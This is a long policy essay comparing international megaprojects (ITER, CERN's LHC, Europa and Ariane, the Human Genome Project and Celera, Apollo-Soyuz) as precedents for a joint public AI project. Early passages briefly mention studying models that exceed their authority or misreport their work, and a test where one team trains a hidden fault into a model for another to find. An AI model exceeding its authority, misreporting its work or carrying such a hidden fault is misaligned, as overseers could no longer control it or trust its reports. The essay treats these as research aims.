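Kennedy's 1961 decision drew on years of preliminary research, which cost far less than Apollo itself. Logsdon saw continuing support for such research as the way governments find out which goals are feasible. AI safety looks more like spaceflight before 1961 than like Apollo afterward. That is a reason to spend more on research now, including in shared public laboratories, but to be wary of promising a solution by a fixed date.

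Better predictions of how models will behave would be one sign of change. Before training a new model, researchers might forecast how often it would exceed its authority or misreport its work. If outside testers found these forecasts accurate for several generations of models, safety research would have something like the link between resources and results that Levin and Maas wanted for AGI. Researchers should then also be able to say what they would do with ten times their budget and how much that work would reduce the risk.

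The tests would also need to be checked. One team could train a hidden fault into a model, and a second team could try to find it without being told what it was. Success would be stronger evidence that the tests work if the second team also found faults in models more capable than the ones it had used to develop its methods, and if it rarely reported faults that did not exist.

Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those fields, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Safety would be much closer to an engineering problem like Apollo's if developers could write such a case before a major training run, independent reviewers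 with the power to stop the run accepted it, and the finished model then behaved as the case predicted.

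## What sharing a project among states does to its cost and speed

People who want states to build AI together expect pooling resources to save time and money, as Britain and the United States expected in 1943. Sceptics point to ITER, which seven members have been building for two decades. But large projects often run late whoever pays for them, so a fair comparison has to separate the effects of sharing from the effects of size and novelty.

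### Most large projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected results from more than 16,000 of them, including computer systems, dams, motorways and Olympic Games. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half came in on budget, 8.5% were on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that the collection has grown to more than 22,000 projects and that the share meeting all three targets is still about 0.5%. This is a strict test, because a project that opens a month late fails it.

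According to Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), nine in ten megaprojects go over budget, and that share has not improved in 70 years. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the same figures for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, so the figures may describe railways and bridges better than laboratories or data centres.

These averages do not separate joint projects from national ones, so they cannot show how sharing affects cost or speed, but they do show that an overrun alone is not evidence against sharing. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more than planned in real terms, while Denver's airport overran by 200% and the Sydney Opera House by 1,400%. Costs for HS2, a British railway, had doubled by 2023 even though the government had dropped parts of the route, as The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports.

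A European audit of eight transport megaprojects that receive EU money, some of which cross borders, comes closer to a direct comparison. By 2025 their real costs had risen 82% above the original estimates, according to Euronews (2026). RailMarket's *EU auditors confirm 2030 TEN-T core network deadline missed* puts the average delay for five of them at 17 years. The Brenner Base Tunnel, between Austria and Italy, should open in 2032 at the earliest. But the Basque high-speed line, which lies entirely in Spain, was due to open in 2010 and will not open before 2030. Eight projects are too few to show whether sharing causes delays, but the national ones in this group were not obviously faster.

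### ITER

ITER grew out of the 1985 summit in Geneva, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for international work on fusion energy. The partners then spent years designing ITER and arguing about where to build it. The United States left in 1999 and returned in 2003. The partners chose France over Japan as the site in 2005 and gave Japan the right to name the first director-general as consolation. The seven members signed the ITER Agreement on 21 November 2006, according to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research.

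The EU covers almost half of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members cover about 9% each. Members contribute mostly in kind, supplying parts or work instead of money. Each member's agency orders parts from its own companies and sends them to France, where the central organisation assembles them. This is a strong form of fair return. The members cared more about their industries learning to build fusion reactors than about getting the cheapest machine.

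Suppose, for illustration, that the tools for making a part cost 10 and each copy costs 5. One factory can make nine copies for 55, but three factories in three countries would need 75 because each has to buy its own tools. The members pay 36% more for the same nine parts, and in return three countries know how to make them instead of one.

Delays also spread from one member to the others. If each of seven members has a 90% chance of delivering on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all seven do so is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A national project with seven contractors has the same problem, but its manager can take work away from a slow contractor. ITER's managers have found this harder. Europe was originally going to make seven of the nine steel sectors in the reactor's main chamber, and South Korea the other two. Moving two of Europe's sectors to Korea required an additional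 agreement in 2016, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) explains.

In 2013 outside reviewers led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that ITER was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". They called the leadership weak and told the council to act like a board of directors. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems two years earlier, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). Osamu Motojima, the director-general, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best person to an important post because of nationality. The council's chairman replied that Motojima had the power to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

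ITER had no agreed schedule at the time, so members had difficulty planning their own work. GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that American officials could not set a firm budget for their 9% share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. Their estimates ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. The Obama administration then asked Congress for only $150 million for 2015, partly because there was no schedule, and the head of the American ITER office warned that the low request would cause further delay.

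A new director-general, who took over in 2015, set up a board with the heads of the members' agencies to speed up decisions. He also combined teams from the agencies and the central organisation. These changes gave the central organisation more control but did not prevent faulty parts. In 2022 engineers found that some of the chamber's sectors were the wrong shape for welding, and they later had to lift one out of the reactor pit for repair.

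Assembly of ITER has gone better since it restarted in April 2025. Workers installed the sixth of nine tokamak modules in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, and the seventh in November. The last two should follow by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)). But ITER's managers had revised that schedule in 2024, moving the start of research to 2035. The original plan was to begin operating in 2016 or 2018, depending on the account.

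ITER's members first expected it to cost €5.9 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). Europe's part alone is now €25.8 billion in 2024 prices. Inflation explains some of the difference, but the European Court of Auditors reports that the estimate rose by about €4.2 billion in one year, mainly because of a new plan. The European agency attributes only €246 million, in 2008 prices, to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

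The auditors also point out that ITER's council has used the 2024 plan without formally approving it. The plan runs to 2059, but the ITER Agreement ends in 2042 and the council can extend it by only ten years. The members will therefore need another agreement to finish the research they have planned.

Even so, nobody has cancelled ITER. Under the agreement, no member could leave for the first ten years, and one that leaves later must still pay its share of construction. In 2014 the senator in charge of the relevant budget threatened to stop American funding, but the United States stayed. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia also remains a member, although the EU has imposed sanctions on it and wants to depend less on its technology.

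One country might not have built ITER quickly either, because nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser fusion experiment, also opened years late and far over budget. Novelty can explain part of ITER's delay, but not why a director-general could not freely choose his staff or why moving two steel sectors took a new agreement.

### Two European rockets

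The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) divided control even further. Britain had cancelled its Blue Streak missile in 1960 and wanted another use for it. Under a convention signed in 1962, Britain supplied the missile as the first stage of the Europa rocket, while France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellite, Belgium and the Netherlands worked on guidance and communications, and Australia provided the launch site.

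Each government managed its own contractors. ELDO's staff could coordinate the work but had little power to order changes, and no one was clearly responsible for problems between two stages. By 1966 the expected cost had more than doubled. Britain threatened to leave, so the other members reduced its share of the cost from about 39% to 27%. Blue Streak worked well when it flew alone, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit. After its last launch failed in November 1971, investigators blamed the management as well as the equipment. The governments abandoned Europa in 1973.

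*The Secret of Apollo* (2002), by the spaceflight historian Stephen Johnson, describes how European managers then adopted NASA's systems management, which they learned partly from NASA and American companies. The European Space Agency, which took over from ELDO and a separate science organisation in 1975, gave its project managers much more control over designs, schedules and changes.

Europe's next rocket, Ariane, was also a joint project, but France paid more than 60% of the cost and its space agency managed the whole design. Under fair return, the other members still received contracts roughly in proportion to their payments. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight in December 1979, six years after the governments approved it. The same countries succeeded while keeping fair return, partly because one agency could now make the stages fit together and partly because Ariane's engineers had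 more experience than Europa's and chose proven technology.

### Two colliders

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was an American particle accelerator in Texas, with a planned ring 83 kilometres long. It would have collided particles at about three times the energy of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion, and by 1993 the estimate exceeded $11 billion.

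American officials promoted the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) as a way to keep the United States ahead in physics, so they were asking potential partners to pay for a machine meant to surpass their own. They sought large foreign contributions only after choosing the design and the site. India offered $50 million, but Japan, the most important prospect, never committed. Congress had to approve new funding every year, and in October 1993 it cancelled the SSC after spending about $2 billion.

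CERN's members approved the LHC 14 months later. Canelli (2026) recalls in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that some of them had been reluctant to commit to a machine of that size. In 1996 Germany, which was paying for reunification, persuaded the others to cut CERN's budget. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than the 2.6 billion originally planned, an overrun of about 18%. CERN borrowed money, cut roughly 800 permanent jobs during construction and moved the opening from 2005 to 2007. The LHC first ran in September 2008, but an electrical fault badly damaged it nine days later, and it did not restart until November 2009.

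Canelli, a physicist who began her doctorate in the United States soon after the SSC's cancellation, thinks the difference was "the willingness to see the project through". CERN's treaty made that easier because it commits members to pay their shares. Renegotiation delayed the LHC, but no single parliament could have ended it as Congress ended the SSC.

The LHC's 18% overrun was low for a megaproject, but the treaty explains only part of that result because the two colliders also differed in other ways. CERN reused an existing 27-kilometre tunnel and already had an experienced staff, while the Americans started a new laboratory on an empty site. CERN also controlled the LHC's basic design and ordered 1,232 nearly identical main magnets from industry, so much of the work was repetitive.

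The treaty protects CERN's normal budget, but that budget can't cover the full cost of CERN's next machine, so governments will have to make a new commitment. On 22 May 2026, CERN's council unanimously backed the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a 91-kilometre ring, as the LHC's successor. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion, roughly twelve times what CERN's members pay in a year. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the science as settled but the funding as still unresolved.

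### Does sharing trade speed for durability?

ITER and the LHC suggest that joint projects move more slowly but are harder to cancel. Other projects fit this pattern less clearly.

| Project | Who controlled the design | From approval to first results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europa rocket (joint) | Each country, for its own part | 1962–73, without reaching orbit | Cancelled |
| Ariane rocket (joint) | The French space agency | 1973–79 | Successful launcher |
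| Intelsat (joint) | Mainly one company, COMSAT | 1964–65 for the first satellite | Global coverage in 1969 |
| SSC (national) | The American government and its contractors | Approved 1987; none | Cancelled in 1993 |
| LHC (joint) | CERN | 1994–2009 | Found the Higgs boson in 2012 |
| ITER (joint) | A central organisation working through seven agencies | 2006–35, as now planned | Under construction |

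Intelsat and Ariane were joint projects that moved quickly, and in each, one body managed the system and one country paid most of the cost. The Human Genome Project finished early without such strong central control, but its work was easier to divide. If one laboratory fell behind on its part of the genome, the others could carry on, and their results did not have to fit together as exactly as the stages of a rocket.

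Sharing also did not make Europa last. Britain reduced its payments by threatening to leave, and the project ended after years of failures. A treaty helps only if members find it expensive to leave and still believe the project can work. The SSC was also slow and did not last, although one government ran it.

Sharing delays a project most when its parts depend closely on each other and each member controls its own part. A joint project can avoid much of this delay by giving one manager authority over the design, but the members must accept that the manager may overrule their agencies and move work away from their companies. A leading country accepts this easily when it supplies the manager, but the others may not. An AI project modelled on Intelsat would therefore probably be faster than one modelled on ITER but less acceptable to allies.

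A treaty that keeps governments paying for a project is useful when the goal stays valuable for decades, but if the goal changes, it can keep them paying for the wrong thing. The European auditors warn that other countries' fusion projects could make ITER less relevant before it produces its main results. Feore reports that, according to the EU's research commissioner, investors have already put €11.5 billion into fusion start-ups.

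### AI moves in months

The goal changes much faster in AI. OpenAI announced one leading model in September 2026 and released a newer one in November. CERN took nearly five years to go from the first proposal to its legal foundation. The LHC took 15 years from approval to regular operation, so an AI project approved today on the same timetable would begin regular operation in 2041.

An AI data centre, unlike a collider, can start work before it is complete, because it consists of many similar servers that its owner can buy in batches. In 2024 the American company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. Chatham House expects this modular design to let an international AI laboratory grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects.

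Data from other projects support this. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares 23 types of project and finds that those built from repeated modules went over budget by 12% on average, against 54% for the others. Solar farms overran by 1% on average and nuclear waste stores by 233%. In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), Flyvbjerg argues that success in large ventures of any kind depends mainly on modularity, replicability and speed. The comparison does not prove that modules cause the difference, because solar farms are also simpler and safer than nuclear waste stores. But modules plausibly help, because workers who install the same unit hundreds of times can correct early mistakes, as ITER's crews have begun to do with only nine.

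Modules would also make some forms of sharing cheaper. Five countries could each host a similar data centre, and a delay at one would not stop the other four. But most of the money would go on chips, and most members have no company that makes competitive ones. A strict fair-return rule, under which every member's industry must receive its share of the spending, could therefore force the project to buy worse chips or spend years developing its own. To avoid this, members would have to accept access to the computers as their return instead of factory orders.

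Fast construction will not help if the owners decide slowly. The nearest existing test is EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. When AI became a priority in 2024, EuroHPC called for proposals for AI computing centres in September and chose seven in December, with about €765 million in support, which is quick for public money. But the European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC had to cancel or postpone other investments to pay for them. At the end of 2024, EuroHPC also had about €905 million in unspent cash, and 14 of the 39 extra posts it should have filled by the end of 2023 were still vacant.

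EuroHPC could therefore choose sites quickly, but it was slower to hire people and spend its money. The larger AI gigafactories have taken longer to get started. The European Commission announced its plan for them in February 2025 but invited bids only in July 2026, 17 months later. In that time, AI companies released several new models.

Training a frontier model is also harder to divide into separate parts than building the data centre. Researchers have to choose one design, often change it at short notice and sometimes stop a run that is going badly. Each choice affects the rest of the work, as it did with the stages of the Europa rocket. If the members' representatives had to approve every large change, they would often delay training, however fast the data centre was.

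### How a joint AI project could show that it keeps pace

The speed a joint project needs depends on its purpose. A computing centre for academics could be useful with chips that are a year or two old. A safety laboratory has to test models before companies replace them, and an allied developer would have to match the best companies. A single international developer would have no legal competitors, but it would still need to stay ahead of anyone who developed advanced AI illegally.

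EFAI, the new laboratory of seven European countries, offers an early test. The date its researchers get enough working chips for their first large experiment would be a better measure than whether it opens on time in 2027, though an on-time opening would be encouraging. After that, outsiders could look at how many days pass between a request for more compute and the order, and whether the director can move money from a failing team to a promising one without asking all seven governments.

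If EFAI trains models, researchers could measure how many months each one is behind the companies' models. A gap that stayed the same or shrank over three or four generations would be strong evidence that a joint project can keep pace. One good result would not prove much, because a new laboratory can put all its resources into its first model. For a safety laboratory, the equivalent evidence would be that companies use its tests on their newest models before release and change those models because of the results.

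Members could also test their decision-making before they commit tens of billions. They could start with a small joint project on a fixed budget, give one director control of the design, and see within the first year what happens when the director cancels work in a country that paid for it. ELDO's members learned only after several failed launches that nobody could make such a decision.

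## Whether private companies can be brought in

A joint AI project would enter a field where companies already have the best models and most of the money. Among the projects people cite as precedents, only the Human Genome Project had to race a company to its goal. It did well, partly because it had advantages a public AI project would not have.

### How the genome project shared its data

The Human Genome Project began in 1990. Its main aim was to find the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led it and provided nearly three-quarters of the American funding. The rest came from the Department of Energy, where the idea had started.

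Companies competed for the Human Genome Project's scientists from early on. In the early 1990s an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, made a private offer to John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing a small worm's DNA. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) recounts that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for Sulston's work on human DNA instead, largely to keep the genome in public hands. Wellcome and the NIH later funded 90% of the project's human sequencing.

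In February 1996 about 50 people from the project met in Bermuda. Sulston and Waterston proposed that laboratories put every stretch of human sequence longer than 1,000 letters online, preferably within a day. Until then, American policy had allowed six months. Daily release would help laboratories avoid repeating each other's work and make the raw sequence harder to patent, because an inventor cannot claim something already published as new. Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist, objected that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly.

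The two main funders made the rule a condition of their grants. Germany had promised a group of companies three months' privileged access to its data. In March 1997 the heads of the American programmes warned that a country with such a policy was not really taking part, and Germany dropped the policy for its sequencing laboratories within a year. Compliance was looser than the project's reputation suggests, since some centres were still releasing data only every three months in 1997.

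At least one company wanted openness too. The drug maker Merck paid for Waterston's laboratory to publish thousands of gene fragments within 48 hours, because other companies' broad patents could have delayed the development of new drugs. AI companies might support a public project for similar reasons, if it weakened a competitor's control over something they all needed.

### Celera and the race

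In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, which made sequencing machines, announced a company that would sequence the whole human genome by 2001. The Scientist's *Privatizing the Human Genome?* put the cost at $150 million to $300 million. The public laboratories were breaking the genome into large pieces, mapping their order and then sequencing each piece. Venter's company, Celera, planned to break up the entire genome at once and use a supercomputer to put the fragments in order.

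The first official American response was friendly, with an NIH official calling the news "a very exciting development" (Sulston, *The Common Thread*, 2002). Wellcome responded by doubling its commitment, which eventually reached £210 million, so that its laboratory near Cambridge could sequence a third of the genome (Wellcome's *The Human Genome Project*).

The public project also moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft first. The draft was due in December 2001, but in early 1999 the project moved it up to spring 2000. According to Salon's *The great gene race* (2000), the project's scientists had agreed at a meeting in December 1998 that they must compete or face humiliation, and "Ramp Up or Die" became a motto in some laboratories.

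It is hard to tell how much of this acceleration came from the competition. The project's official newsletter credited better machines and maps. In *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Russo reports that Waterston named two causes, new machines and Celera. These causes overlap, because Perkin-Elmer supplied Celera and also sold its machines to the public laboratories. American funding for the project rose by only 19% between 1998 and 2000, so the rivalry probably changed American priorities more than it increased American funding.

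Celera could download the public data, but the public laboratories could not use Celera's in the same way. Sulston called it a "con-job" to sell public data along with the company's own. Talks about working together collapsed in March 2000. That month President Clinton and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, called for free access to raw genome data. Investors took this as a threat to gene patents, and biotechnology shares lost about $30 billion in two days.

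The White House wanted the quarrel to end. Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy invited Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public project, to his house for pizza, and they agreed to finish together. Nature's *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020) describes the joint announcement on 26 June 2000 as "carefully choreographed". The public draft still had more than 150,000 gaps. Both sides published their drafts in February 2001, and Celera then stopped sequencing. The public laboratories continued until April 2003, when fewer than 400 gaps remained.

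Celera's $300 million is not directly comparable with the public project's $3 billion, though people who prefer private research sometimes compare them. The annual figures in the Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to $3.8 billion of American money between 1988 and 2003, only a small part of which went on human sequencing. The rest went on mice, worms, new technology and studies of disease, among other things. Pihl-Carey puts the cost of the public draft alone at about $300 million worldwide, the same as Celera's upper estimate. Venter's statement that a relatively small team did the job in "only nine months" leaves out the public data that Celera used.

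### What closed data did to research

Between 2001 and 2003 Celera sold access to its genome data, for which drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial work, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. These terms mattered most for the 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that Celera had sequenced but the public project had not. Each of these genes became free for everyone once the public project had sequenced it.

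Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured the effect of Celera's restrictions. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered genetic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

This comparison could mislead, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, which may have left Celera with less interesting ones. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time, and found that research on them increased when the restrictions ended. She also compared Celera genes freed in 2002 with those freed in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the difference in timing was close to random. The three methods gave similar results, and Williams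 concluded that Celera's terms had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

Still, if competition from Celera sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by even a few months, the benefit could have outweighed the loss on one gene in seventeen. Williams suggests that a public body might have done better to pay Celera a lump sum to release its data.

Patents seem to have done less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found no important effect on later research. This may be because a patent is a public document, so scientists can read it and often work on the gene without the owner objecting, whereas Celera controlled access to the data. The leading AI companies mostly work as Celera did, keeping their best models and selling access by contract. Celera's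 record is therefore the better guide to how their terms might affect science, although a model differs from a list of genes in many ways.

### A fixed share for ethics

The genome project also set aside part of its budget to study its own social effects, starting at 3% and rising to 5% in 1992. Congress later made 5% the minimum for the NIH's genome institute, which came to about $19 million in 2003. Researchers used the money to study privacy, consent, and how insurers and employers might misuse genetic information.

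The programme became a model for bioethics research. Its influence on the law is harder to measure. Lilian Coral, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, links worries about the genome to the American health privacy law of 1996, but that law also had other purposes. A 2008 law fits those worries more closely, because it stops American health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. It followed years of research and debate that the programme had helped fund.

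A joint AI project could easily copy the genome project's practice of setting aside a fixed share of its budget for ethics. On a budget of $100 billion a year, 5% would be $5 billion, more than the United States spent on the entire genome project. But the ethics programme could only study and advise, not stop the sequencing. An AI project that needed someone with the power to stop a dangerous training run would have to grant that power separately.

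### How much the companies spend

Celera was a small company facing a large public project. In AI the proportions are reversed.

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, the new European laboratory | More than €1 billion at first | From 2026 |
| American funding for the genome project | $3.8 billion, not adjusted for inflation | 1988–2003 |
| Microsoft's planned infrastructure spending | $80 billion | 2025 |
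| Apollo | $309 billion in 2025 dollars | 1960–73 |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | About $895 billion | Future years |

The last figure comes from a securities filing of 2 November 2026, which Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic alone has promised to spend almost three times what Apollo cost, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The commitments stretch over years, and Anthropic might renegotiate some of them if its business did badly. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge.

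The supply of computing power is also growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would have grown 3.7-fold in the 17 months that the European Commission took to invite bids for its AI gigafactories. An order equal to 4% of the world's quarterly sales at the start would have equalled about 1% by the end. The share bought by a fixed budget would shrink less, because newer chips provide more computing power for the money.

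European governments pooled their money for CERN because physicists needed accelerators that no single country could afford and no investor wanted to fund. Frontier AI is not generally short of money, but public funds can still pay for things that investors neglect, such as compute for academics and safety research that every developer can use. A few billion a year could make a real difference in these areas. Matching the companies at the frontier would cost far more, and the main reason to do it would be public control.

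### Four ways to involve companies

Governments could hire the companies, make them part-owners, require them to give access, or compete with them.

NASA spent most of Apollo's money on contractors but kept control of the design, which it could do because nobody else was buying Moon rockets. AI companies have many other customers. Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year, so a government that wanted the company to work only for a joint project would have to replace most of that income. A contract for one task, such as building a secure data centre or a tool for testing models, would be much cheaper and would let the company continue its own work.

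COMSAT, half owned by telecommunications companies, is the precedent for making companies part-owners. AI companies need governments for power lines, permits and protection from foreign spies, but they depend on government less than AT&T did, so they could demand better terms. A joint project could also buy particular results, as Williams suggested for Celera's data. For example, it might pay a company to publish a safety method. The price would be hard to set, because the company would know much better than the buyer what the method was worth.

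The genome project could compel its own laboratories because they needed grants, but Celera didn't need them. Governments would have to use the law to compel a company like Celera. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its existing patents to other American companies, most of them for free. Ordering companies to share AI models would be riskier, because patents are already public, whereas anyone could use a stolen copy of a model. Sastry and colleagues warn that even reporting on compute can reveal commercial secrets. A safety laboratory could avoid some of the danger by testing models on the company's own computers.

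The genome project is the precedent for a public project competing with a private company. The public laboratories had an eight-year start and could afford to match Celera's spending. Venter said that drug companies had signed up "knowing damn well" that the data would be public within two years, so Celera was selling a head start. The sequence also kept its value, so once the public version was complete, scientists had little reason to pay for another one. A public AI model, by contrast, might be out of date within months, even if it matched the best commercial model on the day of its release.

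Coral wants governments to follow the genome project by building an open public language model, with rules for AI modelled on those agreed in Bermuda. She concedes that AI has no clear end point and that much of the technology is already in use. She also cites an estimate that the $3.8 billion the United States spent on the genome produced $796 billion of economic activity. That figure overstates the project's own effect, since companies such as Celera would have built part of the genetics industry anyway.

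Public competition with the companies looks most promising for results that last. A good scientific dataset or a method for detecting deception could remain useful through several generations of models, and a public project could publish it without having to train better models than the companies do. The Bermuda rule would also suit such results better than a powerful model, which nobody could recall once it was released.

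### When companies cooperate with each other

The genome laboratories could meet, exchange results and divide the work because they were not selling a product. Each centre declared which stretches of DNA it planned to sequence, and from 1997 it could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before. AI companies that divided research this way could be taken to court under American antitrust law. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

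The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared test for dangerous behaviour need not affect what customers can buy or how much they pay. An agreement to delay new models is much closer to what a cartel does, even if the delay is meant for safety.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar public statements are not normally enough to prove an agreement, so the case may be hard to win, but it could make company lawyers nervous about any meeting between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver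 to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Their caution is reasonable, because companies could use a broad exemption to protect their profits or keep out smaller competitors. But the September suit shows the weakness of guidance, which clarifies what regulators will tolerate but does not stop private customers from suing.

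Under the US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. Companies that register their venture with the government and later lose an antitrust suit risk paying only the actual losses, rather than three times that amount. This could protect companies that develop safety tests together. It would do little to protect an agreement to slow down AI development, which would probably need a separate law. If Congress itself limited the pace of development for all companies, they would not need such an agreement.

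A public project could also reduce the legal risk by dealing with each company separately. It could collect accident reports from all of them and publish what the reports had in common, as long as it did not pass one company's plans to another.

### How a public project could matter without leading

The genome project changed what Celera could sell, even while Celera claimed to be ahead. A public AI project might similarly lead companies to lower their prices for scientists, promise not to reuse unpublished ideas or admit more outside testers. Researchers could check for this effect by tracking the companies' terms. The evidence would be stronger if the terms improved most in the fields that the public model served best.

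Governments could also test whether public compute produces research that would not otherwise happen. EFAI or the gigafactories will probably receive more good applications than they can accept. If they chose among equally good applications by lottery, researchers could follow the winners and losers for several years, much as Williams followed genes that became free at different times. It would be a modest success if the winners published more papers, and a more impressive one if they found faults in commercial models that the companies had missed, or made discoveries that the losers could not make with the tools they could buy.

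The hardest thing to predict is how far a public model can lag behind the best commercial one and still be worth using. Scientists could test this by trying both on the same set of unsolved problems every six months. If the public model kept solving most of what the commercial one could, a public project would not need to lead. But if the important discoveries kept coming only from the newest models, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did, scientists would still depend on the companies for their most important work.

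## Whether rival powers can share a project

A joint AI project that leaves out either the United States or China will still have a strong competitor. Governments have shared projects with their main rival before, most often in space. The United States has worked there on and off since 1962, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia, and the two countries still run a space station together.

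### Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing

Kennedy privately proposed a joint Moon landing to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in Vienna in June 1961, only about ten days after asking Congress to pay for an American one. Khrushchev declined. A year later the two governments agreed to cooperate on a much smaller scale by exchanging weather satellite data, mapping the Earth's magnetic field and testing radio links using an American balloon satellite.

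Kennedy tried again in public on 20 September 1963, when he asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". Logsdon, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks he was serious. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its missiles from Cuba the previous autumn, the two countries had just signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, and Kennedy saw space as a possible next step. He also worried about the cost of Apollo and ordered three reviews of it in 1963, the last of which considered cancelling the landing. NASA was slow to suggest ways of working with the Soviets, so on 12 November, ten days before his death, Kennedy told Webb to take charge of the planning.

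The Soviet government never formally answered Kennedy's proposal for a joint Moon landing. Khrushchev said in October 1963 that it had no current plans to send people to the Moon, which was probably true, since it approved a landing programme only in August 1964. His son Sergei recalled decades later that Khrushchev had come round to a joint landing that autumn, but gave up the idea after Kennedy's death because he did not trust Johnson. This is one relative's memory, so it is weak evidence that a joint landing was ever likely.

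Congress disliked the offer and barred NASA, in the law that funded it for the next year, from spending money on a joint Moon landing with any other country without congressional consent. A president who wanted to share an AI project with China would also need Congress to fund it.

### Apollo-Soyuz

By 1970 the race to the Moon was over, and an explosion on Apollo 13 had reminded the United States and the Soviet Union that neither could rescue the other's crews. Their engineers met in Moscow that October to discuss a common docking system. On 24 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to join an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft in orbit in 1975. Two days later, at the same summit, Nixon signed the first treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles.

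The American and Soviet spacecraft could not dock as they were, because each country used its own incompatible version of a probe on one ship that fitted into a cone on the other. The engineers replaced these with a pair of nearly identical rings, each with three guide plates and a set of latches. Either ship could take the active role in docking, so neither country had to accept the passive one. The two countries agreed on the dimensions of the surfaces that would touch and the forces at contact, and then each built its own ring. The American ring absorbed the shock of contact hydraulically, while the Soviet ring used an electromechanical system. Engineers tested the two together on the ground before the flight.

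The cabin air was a harder problem. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at sea-level pressure. Anyone who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked decompression sickness, as divers do when they surface too fast. NASA built an airlock to connect the ships, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of normal while the ships were docked, which shortened the wait in the airlock.

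The project made the Soviet Union reveal more about its spaceflights than it ever had. Soviet engineers told NASA how three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971. American astronauts visited the launch site at Baikonur, and Soviet television showed the launch live. But the Soviet Union flew a crewed rehearsal in December 1974 and told NASA only after it took off. Neither country had to hand over detailed designs for the rest of its spacecraft.

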